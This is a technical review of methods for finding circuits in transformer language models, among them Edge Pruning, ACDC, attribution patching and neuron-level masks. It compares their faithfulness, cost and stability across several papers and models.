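They tested the method on prompts it had not seen during the search, whereas earlier work had often used the same prompts for both. These are the results for the name task with 30 sentence templates, with about 3.4% of the edges kept:

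| | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC's circuit is worse than a guess by this measure. Edge Pruning runs for a fixed number of steps, so it takes about as long with 100,000 examples as with 200. With 200 examples, it reuses each one hundreds of times.

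Bhaskar and colleagues also report that Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges than ACDC to be equally faithful on this task. That ACDC circuit kept 3.2% of the edges, and a circuit of about that size scored 0.92, so it was not hard to match. On a single-template version of the task and on a pronoun task, Edge Pruning was about as good as the other methods for larger circuits and slightly better for small ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that scoring edges one at a time is good enough when the task is simple.

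A compiled transformer provides a stricter test because its correct circuit is known. Edge Pruning recovered every edge in two of them, one that computes the share of x's in a list so far and one that reverses a list. For the second program, Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble setting the strength of the penalty until they trained for 6,000 steps. The method can therefore find the right circuit with suitable settings, but the correct circuit of an ordinary language model isn't known, so the settings can't be checked against it.

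### Edge Pruning in CodeLlama-13B

The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, where each search ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False", given either an instruction or three worked examples. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit for each kind of prompt and then tested both circuits, and the edges they share, on both kinds:

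| | Edges | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit for the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit for the examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit's accuracy is within three percentage points of the full model's on its own kind of prompt, but the instruction circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of prompts. If both always answer "True" or "False", these figures mean that the circuit is wrong and the model is right on about 6% of prompts, and the reverse is true on about 4%.

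Bhaskar and colleagues conclude from the shared edges that one mechanism explains much of the behaviour with both kinds of prompt. That seems fair for the instruction prompts. For the prompts with examples, keeping only the shared edges lowers accuracy by 21 points, so the model probably also relies on something else. The researchers examined only a small region of the circuit by hand, because even a thousand edges are hard to interpret.

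### Masks for neurons

Edge masks become impractical when the units are neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons but about 10¹¹ pairs of neurons in different layers. Adam, a common optimiser, stores four numbers for each mask value it learns: the value, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, these take about 1.6 terabytes for the edges and 7 megabytes for the neurons. Neuron-level searches therefore put masks on units and give up information about edges.

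Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learn masks for attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads and individual neurons in a single search. They also mask the coordinates of the attention and MLP outputs, which they call neurons too. For GPT-2 small this takes 55,465 learned numbers, about one per unit. Their loss is

(1 − λ) × (KL divergence + margin loss) + λ × price

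The margin loss is positive whenever the right answer's logit isn't far enough above the wrong answer's. Unlike pure output matching, it rewards the right answer even when the full model gets it wrong.

The penalty for keeping units has to be balanced across levels. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP blocks and 36,864 MLP neurons, so if every unit carried the same penalty, a block would count no more than one of its 3,072 neurons. Haider and colleagues scale the penalty at each level to between 0 and 1, so removing one block lowers the block penalty as much as removing 3,072 neurons lowers the neuron penalty. When the search removes a block or head, it also removes everything inside it.

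| GPT-2 small | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Neurons removed | KL | KL, Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 76.4% | 50% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 0.169 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 77.8% | 75% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 0.070 |
| Comparing years | 93.8% | 50% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 0.044 |

Accuracy on all three tasks was about the same as for Edge Pruning, or slightly better. But the outputs on the first two were much further from the full model's, so these circuits give the right answer without matching the model's probabilities very well. Haider and colleagues emphasise that Edge Pruning removed no MLP neurons, which was to be expected because it treats each MLP block as one unit.

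The name circuit still has 9,735 neurons, which form about 10¹⁹ paths with one neuron in each of its six MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues found agreement circuits with only about 200 neurons, but they left all the attention heads intact and used mean ablation, so the neuron counts aren't directly comparable.

The computation is the method's clearest advantage:

| | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
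| Haider and colleagues | 350 s | 6.3 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 72.8 GB |

Edge attribution patching used so much memory because it loaded the whole dataset as one batch. Smaller batches would use less. Edge Pruning has to store every unit's output separately, so its memory use is harder to reduce.

Haider and colleagues also ran their search on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. On the pronoun task, the search removed 94.5% of the heads and 80.9% of the neurons, leaving about 88,000 neurons. A researcher would need a second method to find a path among them.

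Edge masks are more practical once a first search has removed most of the units. In GPT-2 small, Haider and colleagues applied edge pruning to the heads and blocks that remained. On the name task, this raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1% and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%, using 1.3 GB of extra memory. Edge pruning restores some information about routes, but only between whole heads and blocks.

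### Attribution before masks

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast approximate method before Edge Pruning. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They rank all edges with edge attribution patching, discard those with very low scores, and learn masks for the rest. The scores also set the starting values of log α, between −1 and 1, which influences the search but doesn't decide its result. With the formula above, the lowest-scoring edge has a 65% chance of a mask above 0 at the first step, and the highest-scoring edge has a 93% chance.

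On the name task in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges removed, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Attribution, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

Accuracy here means agreement with the circuit that researchers found by hand. The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and does only slightly worse on each of these measures.

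Gu and colleagues also looked at four heads that stop later heads from copying the wrong name. Attribution patching gave these heads low scores and did not recover all of them when used alone to produce a small circuit. The hybrid kept all four, because its first cut was lenient and the masks then measured their effect alongside the other heads. Gu and colleagues didn't tune the first cut, and they tested only this one task and model.

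### Models trained with few weights

One can train a model that is easier to search instead of improving the search. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually lowered the number kept during the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

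They then used their step-function masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. They fixed each unit outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. At the same task accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

Some of this reduction comes from counting edges, which are nonzero weights. In a dense model nearly every weight is nonzero, so five neurons that read from ten coordinates have 50 edges whether or not each one matters. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post, reports a replication that counted units instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third the advantage was smaller, and one of the sparse models had no advantage.

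The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges, and is close to a neuron path that a person can read. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so there are few other routes to rule out.

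Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Both the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. This is better evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the original task, because the search had not optimised for predicting the mistake.

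Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They consider such models unlikely ever to match frontier models. The search leaves in some units that do almost nothing, and removing these by hand and interpreting the result took about a day per circuit.

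Sparse training doesn't directly explain an existing model either. As a first step toward that, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

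*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. If this result holds, researchers could read some edges directly from the weights, without a mask search for each task.

### Seeds, prices and rounding

Because the search starts from random values, two runs can return different circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds per task. The circuits' sizes and KL divergences hardly varied, but their edges did. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges in at least one of the two. The result was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, and slightly below 0.5 on the pronoun task. Two circuits of 300 edges score 0.5 if they share 200, so a third of each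 is missing from the other. With a suitable loss, masks can be trained to produce circuits that have no edges in common.

Haider and colleagues found highly consistent heads and layer sizes across five seeds in Llama 3.2 1B. This consistency doesn't show that the same neurons survive within each layer.

The result also depends on λ, the penalty for keeping units. Haider and colleagues chose it for each task and model from a few trial runs, with values between 0.7 and 0.95. Task performance stayed stable up to about 0.975 for GPT-2 and 0.85 for Llama 3.2 1B, then dropped sharply. Task performance is therefore little help in choosing among values below these points, even though they can produce different circuits.

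Masks that end training between 0 and 1 cause a third problem. Suppose two units each contribute 2, but the output can't exceed 2. With both masks at 0.5, the output is exactly 2. One unit would be enough, but because the masks are equal, any rounding threshold either keeps both units or removes both and leaves an output of 0. Drawing the masks at random during training discourages this solution, because the output is too low whenever both masks happen to be small.

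Training can still leave some masks between 0 and 1, which then have to be rounded. In Edge Pruning, the rounding threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the number of edges to keep. Haider and colleagues keep any unit with log α above about −1.6. A unit with log α = −1 is therefore included in full in the final circuit, although its median mask during training is only 0.12. Because rounding can change a unit's mask this much, faithfulness should be measured after rounding.

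### Circuits that the model does not use

The most serious risk of a mask search is that it may select a subnetwork that does the task in a way the full model doesn't. A large model has so many possible subnetworks that some may work this way.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* demonstrates this with a nonsense task. Given an opening such as "when leo ran to the beach," a circuit from a small sparse model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model itself doesn't do this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 units that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten units. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 units is still very few for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

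Circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In one circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, whereas in the full model it attended to the name to choose the pronoun. The circuit still chose the right pronoun because its remaining units were active almost only on names. In another circuit, a unit detected the gender of the first name, although in the full model its activation at the last word didn't depend on that name.

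The post also tested whether circuits generalise like the full model. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", a circuit can predict "him" because Leo is male or because Mia is female. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so both rules worked. The full model predicted the right pronoun in 89% of these sentences and in 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Of 100 searches with different seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the circuits they found used only the second rule.

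One possible cause is normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the output. Suppose the full model's stream has size 10 and a component of 4 in the direction of the right answer. Normalisation reduces that component to 0.4. If a circuit's stream has size 2 and a component of 1, the normalised component is 0.5, which is larger than the full model's. Holding the divisor at its value in the full model produced much larger circuits. These generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

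Haider and colleagues argue that counterfactual ablation limits this risk. Setting units to zero or to their average creates unusual activations, and the search may find a new solution that works only with those activations. Counterfactual values instead supply evidence for the wrong answer, so the circuit has to contain the units that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The post's searches used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, though according to its conclusion, mean ablation might have been more faithful.

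Matching the full model's output is a second safeguard. The nonsense circuit had a low loss because the search rewarded the answers "is" and "when". Minimising the KL divergence from the full model would have penalised those answers, since the full model doesn't give them. But this wouldn't have helped with the sentences with two names, because both rules give the same answer as the full model on the training sentences. To distinguish the rules, the search would have needed sentences with two names of the same gender.

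Bhaskar and colleagues, who use both safeguards, also checked their circuits by removing each edge separately from the circuit and from the full model. The edges that mattered most to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered a little to the circuit and not at all to the model, perhaps because the model has backup routes that the circuit lacks. The researchers still warn that a circuit whose outputs match the model's perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

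Cancellation is one way this can happen. In the four-neuron network with an input of 1, the direct edges from A and B to the output contribute 2 and −2. Removing both leaves the output at 6, so a mask search lowers its sparsity penalty by dropping them. Counterfactual ablation doesn't help if the counterfactual input is −1, because the contributions become −2 and 2 and still cancel.

A commenter on the post proposes letting an adversary choose which of the discarded parts to ablate. In this example, the adversary would ablate A's edge and leave B's intact, which lowers the output from 6 to 4 with zero ablation and to 2 with the counterfactual. This would push the search toward keeping A's edge. The commenter adds that the adversary should make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

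## How the pruning choice changes the reported circuit

Take an output that two neurons, a and b, produce together:

output = min(1, a + b)

Both activations are 1, so the output is 1, and either neuron alone would be enough to produce it. With a baseline of 0, five common methods can between them return every possible circuit:

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Neurons kept | Question behind the score |
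|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | Neither | Would a slightly different activation change the output? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | How much does each neuron add as both rise from 0 to 1? |
| Ablating one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | Neither | Does the output need this neuron while the other is active? |
| Sequential ablation | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | Whichever comes last | Does the output need this neuron after the removals so far? |
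| Learned mask | – | – | Either, depending on the seed | What is the smallest set that reproduces the output? |

The plain gradient is 0 because the output has saturated. As both neurons increase from 0, the gradient is 1 until each reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so integrated gradients gives each neuron 0.5. Sequential ablation, which ACDC uses, removes the first neuron without changing the output and then has to keep the other. A mask search with a penalty of, say, 0.1 per neuron does best by keeping one, and which one it keeps depends on the random draws during training.

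Each result is correct for the question being asked, but it is a mistake to conclude that neither neuron matters because neither is necessary, or to present b alone as the way the network produces its output. Faithfulness is 1 for a, for b and for the pair, so only a completeness test reveals the spare neuron. Someone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about both neurons, though one is enough to predict the output.

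Exact ties are rare in a trained model, but near ties can cause the same problem. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.9 on one prompt, and the values are swapped on another. With a threshold of 0.05, sequential ablation keeps only a for the first prompt and only b for the second, whatever the visiting order. The two circuits have nothing in common, yet the first circuit outputs 0.9 on the second prompt, close to the full network's 1. Comparing only their components would suggest that the network handles the prompts differently, so we have to run each circuit on the other's inputs to tell whether the two are really different.

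### 75 circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such a test on five Pythia language models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and has to predict the target. In four conditions, the researchers drew all the words in a prompt from a single frequency band, based on how often each word occurs in the training data. A fifth condition mixed words in their natural proportions. The copying rule was the same in every condition. With three fresh datasets per condition and model, ACDC produced 75 circuits over attention heads and MLP blocks, using about 736 GPU-hours.

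Two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, which at first suggests that the circuits are specialised. Overlap is again the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two circuits. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits for rarer words were larger and scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones.

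To check whether the differences serve a purpose, the researchers started from the edges that all five conditions share. They added the edges found in only one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the edges' own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
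| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Edges that ACDC selected only for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the largest model, the gain on other frequency bands was 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The selection was also unstable, with only 1% to 2% of these edges appearing in all three runs for their band. When the researchers scored importance with another method, most of the edges ranked close to or below the cutoff, which is consistent with near ties where small differences between prompts can determine whether an edge is selected.

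The edges shared by all five conditions reached 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, compared with 71% in the smallest. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition is too strict if the search picks among edges that can substitute for one another. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

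In another experiment, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In models with 160 million parameters or more, the output then followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The threshold strongly affected the size of the circuits but had little effect on this conclusion. Moving one step up or down in the sweep changed the number of edges by a factor of two to three, so the diagrams looked very different, but the ratio of the two gains in the table moved by at most 5.5 percentage points.

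Changing the method made a bigger difference. At equal size, circuits made of the edges that integrated gradients ranked highest were far less accurate than ACDC's. In the largest model, an integrated-gradients circuit with five times as many edges as ACDC's gave the right word in only 60% of cases, compared with 88% for ACDC's. The two methods' circuits overlapped by between 0.28 and 0.60 at equal size across the five models. Neither method found a clear advantage for the frequency band on which it was run, so they gave similar results for the bands despite differences in the edges they selected.

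### Counting edges that the circuit doesn't have

A circuit's score also depends on which edges the test keeps active. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any unit where a selected edge starts.

In the four-neuron network, the path through B and D has a different error under edge-level and source-level evaluation, although the reported circuit is the same. In both cases the input is 1 and all discarded edges are set to 0. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the path's three edges, so B is −2, D is −4 and the output is 8, while the full network outputs 6. Source-level evaluation keeps all nine edges that leave the input, B and D. D now also receives 1 from the input, so its value is −3 and it contributes 6 to the output. The direct edges from B and the input to the output add −2 and 1, for an output of 5. This reduces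 the error from 2 to 1.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the edges common to all five conditions scored 22 to 85 percentage points higher in accuracy when evaluated at source level than at edge level. The gain was largest in the largest model, where accuracy was about 12% at edge level and seems to be about 97% at source level. According to the paper, most circuit studies evaluate at the level of units.

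Source-level evaluation poses a serious problem for anyone looking for a path, because it gives identical scores to any two circuits whose edges start from the same units, even if the edges lead to different places. It can support the claim that unit A matters, but not that A acts through unit C.

### Would the test notice a real difference?

Finding no specialisation is informative only if the method could have detected it, so the researchers built a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different units.

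In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and circuits for different rules by 0.21, compared with about 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. Mechanisms in a pretrained model might share many more units and be harder to separate.

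The researchers also repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement. Circuits scored at most 1.9 percentage points better on their own band than on other bands, a statistically significant difference in only one of the five models. Edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy, but these shared sets were about as large as an ordinary circuit (28 to 367 edges, compared with 30 to 386 for the average circuit). Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and circuits for common words now transferred better in four of the five models, so the asymmetry on the copying task probably came from the size of its circuits.

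This result doesn't rule out every difference. On the copying task, the test could miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The search merged token positions, so it could not show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. It also treated each MLP block as a single unit, so the circuits would look the same even if rare and common words passed through entirely different neurons in the same block.

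### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Varying the input and comparing the resulting circuits is a fairly weak test of whether a circuit is unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead searched for a second circuit as different as possible from the first. They learned masks over the edges between heads and blocks in GPT-2 small, with all discarded edges set to zero. The loss favored small circuits that did the task and whose removal made the rest of the model fail at it. For the second search, they added a penalty for each edge shared with the first circuit.

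The task was to choose between two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary":

| | Edges | Accuracy | Accuracy of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First circuit | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Second circuit | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. That is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share out of the model's 32,491 candidates, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. The overlap is still small for two circuits that both do the task perfectly. On eight other tasks, most of them grammatical, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

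The two circuits don't seem to be independent ways for GPT-2 small to choose the name. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to about what guessing would give (last column of the table). If the second circuit were independent, the model should still get the answer right, just as neuron b still produces an output of 1 without neuron a. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model isn't interfering with it.

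A search in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) points to the same conclusion. The researchers removed a whole circuit, ranked the surviving edges again with integrated gradients, and found almost no working replacement in any of four models. Their task and method differ from those of the GPT-2 small search, and they could not reuse any edges, whereas that search could reuse 96. The researchers note that they could have missed a backup spread over many more edges.

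### A core after all?

Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times per task. When only the random seed changed, the circuits for the name task had 987 edges on average, and just 20 edges appeared in all of them. With the penalty on overlap, the number of shared edges fell to 11. They take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 runs is an unfair test of a core, because it would shrink almost any circuit. Suppose the one true circuit had 1,000 edges and each run independently had a 90% chance of finding each edge. Only about 120 edges would appear in all 20 runs, while a majority vote, like the three-of-five rule in the Pythia experiments, would keep nearly all 1,000. The 11 edges are also hard to dismiss, since a circuit made of only those edges produced the right name more than 90% of the time.

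Within those 11 edges, the researchers found three that reach 86.7% by themselves. They form a single path:

input → first MLP block → one attention head in layer 10 → output

This is about the simplest path that could be reported for this task, but there is reason to doubt that the model chooses the name this way. Wang and colleagues found that this head is one of several that push against the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, the head gets no information about where to attend, so it may attend evenly to all the words and lower a name's logit each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" would fall more, leaving "Mary" as the answer. If that guess is right, the circuit chooses the name by counting, and a sentence that repeats "Mary" more often than "John" should make it choose the wrong name.

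Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so the damage from removing a second must come from other paths that use the same edges. The edges therefore matter in combination, which ablating them one at a time would have missed.

Without the three edges, the search found no circuit that worked on the whole task. Chen and colleagues then split the prompts by which name comes first and searched each half separately, still without those edges, and this time the search did find working circuits. They conclude that even the small core is dispensable. The result could also mean that GPT-2 small uses a different mechanism for each order, and that both mechanisms share the three edges.

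### Why so many circuits can fit

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits for the same behaviour. If each edge adds some amount to the output, different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 edges out of 40. If each edge contributes between −1 and 1, every total lies between −10 and 10, a range that contains 20,000 steps of 0.001. On average, more than 40,000 sets fall into each step. A circuit also doesn't have to match the total closely, as long as the correct answer still scores highest.

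The argument proves that such sets exist, assuming that contributions are roughly additive, but it doesn't show that the model uses them separately. In this example, all 40 edges are active at once, and any set of ten whose total matches the full sum does so by coincidence. A good score is therefore weaker evidence for a circuit when the search had more sets to choose from.

Researchers can count the alternative explanations in a tiny network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes the XOR of two inputs, and reports 85 circuits within it that do this perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit allowed 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks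 had exactly one explanation.

The number fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to about four. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks, but a result from so few gates may not carry over to them.

### Order, names and objectives

Some variation comes from choices that ought not to matter. ACDC normally visits the heads within a layer in numerical order, but the numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled that order on the name task and kept the threshold fixed. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run. Visiting order had the same kind of effect in the four-neuron example, where it determined whether C stayed in the circuit.

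Edge attribution patching has no visiting order, but its circuits still changed when the researchers changed the names in the prompts. The more edges they kept, the less the circuits overlapped. This is likely because the strongest edges are the same for all names, and keeping more edges adds ones whose scores are nearly tied.

The results for Edge Pruning are the most informative, because they show that the variation can be reduced. With different random seeds on the name task:

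| What the search tries to match | Average number of edges | Edges in every run | Lowest overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | 320 | 35 | 0.064 |
| The full model's probabilities for all words | 499 | 226 | 0.340 |

Many different circuits can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but far fewer can also reproduce the probabilities of thousands of other words. Chen and colleagues regard the greater agreement under the stricter objective as partly an illusion, since the extra edges may serve the general output and not the task. They may be right, but the looser objective also admits more circuits that reach the right answer through a mechanism the full model doesn't use.

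Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied several settings of edge attribution methods in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. In the instruction-tuned Llama, on a task about comparing years, one combination of settings gave a circuit that overlapped by only 0.086 with the most typical one. On the name task, one overlap was only 0.071, but the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. Because these circuits mostly fail, their differences are weak evidence about circuits that work. The year circuits are better evidence, since most of them disagreed with the model on only about 20% of the prompts.

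### The sample of prompts

Averaging over prompts hides how much an edge's effect changes from one prompt to the next. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of edges in GPT-2 small by patching them, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

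If an edge's score has a standard deviation of half its mean, the average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 5% of its value, or 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. That is precise enough to separate strong edges from weak ones, but not to classify the many edges with scores close to the cutoff. We should therefore expect the strongest edges to stay in the reported circuit, while those near the cutoff move in or out depending on which prompts are sampled.

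To see how this affects whole circuits, they drew 100 new samples, with replacement, from each dataset and repeated the search on each sample. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The lower overlap for samples from the same dataset is a little surprising, but it may arise because a sample drawn with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them, and so contains too few different ones.

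Using more prompts won't help if the model doesn't process them all in the same way. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt. They start from a head that affects the answer and ask why it attends to a particular word. They split the head's input into contributions from earlier units, then remove the largest contributions until the head no longer attends to that word. They add the units that made those contributions to the circuit and repeat the procedure for any attention heads among them. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this gives about 85 units and 154 connections per prompt.

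The circuits fell into clear groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depended strongly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller differences in wording. The same head could appear in several groups but receive different information in each. A search that averages over all prompts would report one circuit containing that head and hide these differences. This may also explain why, in GPT-2 small, forbidding three edges ruled out a circuit for both name orders together but not for each order alone.

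Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from another, so some of the differences could be as harmless as those between frequency bands. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results of this kind for GPT-2, using edge attribution patching. The circuit found on prompts with the answer's name first had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the names reversed. The circuit found on the reversed prompts reached only 0.12 on its own prompts. Both circuits perform so poorly on their own prompts that their failure on the other prompts can't show that the model uses two mechanisms.

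### Sets of neurons that each change the answer

Nearly all of this evidence is about heads and whole MLP blocks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons in three models with one to two billion parameters. To answer one question correctly with "Scar", the model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model reads the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then answered "Simba". Over all questions of this type, the swap made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping 12 random neurons never did.

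Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

Changing either subset is enough to change the answer, unlike with the spare routes a and b, where changing one neuron has no effect. Simple addition may largely explain this. If the right answer leads by 2 and each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5, any five of them will change the answer, and the 12 can form two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, so any two such groups must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff after looking at some of the data and presents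 the comparison as exploratory.

Saying that 12 neurons hold the answer is an overstatement if four are enough. But finding two separate groups of four may only mean that the model had low confidence in its answer, not that it has two mechanisms.

### Equivalent circuits or blurred ones

These results may mean that the model contains many interchangeable circuits and that each search returns a sample of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and Chen and colleagues both conclude roughly this. The results may instead mean that the model uses one mechanism for each kind of prompt and that the methods are too coarse to isolate it. These methods average over prompts that the model handles differently, merge token positions, rely on noisy scores and accept any circuit that gives the right answer.

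If the circuits are interchangeable, they should keep varying no matter how many prompts the search uses or how exact its score is, and a circuit found on one group of prompts should work on another. If the methods are too coarse, the circuits should become more alike as the noise falls, the objective gets stricter and the prompts get more uniform, and circuits for prompts that the model processes differently should fail on each other's prompts. Méloux and colleagues draw a related distinction between instability, which better data and estimates might fix, and non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They measured instability and do not claim to have shown non-identifiability.

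The evidence is mixed. The frequency-band results fit the first reading well, because the circuits differ but still work on each other's prompts. Edge Pruning gives the second reading some support, because a stricter objective raised the lowest overlap from 0.06 to 0.34. That is still far from agreement, and nobody has taken the prompts, the scores and the objective as far as they can go in the same experiment.

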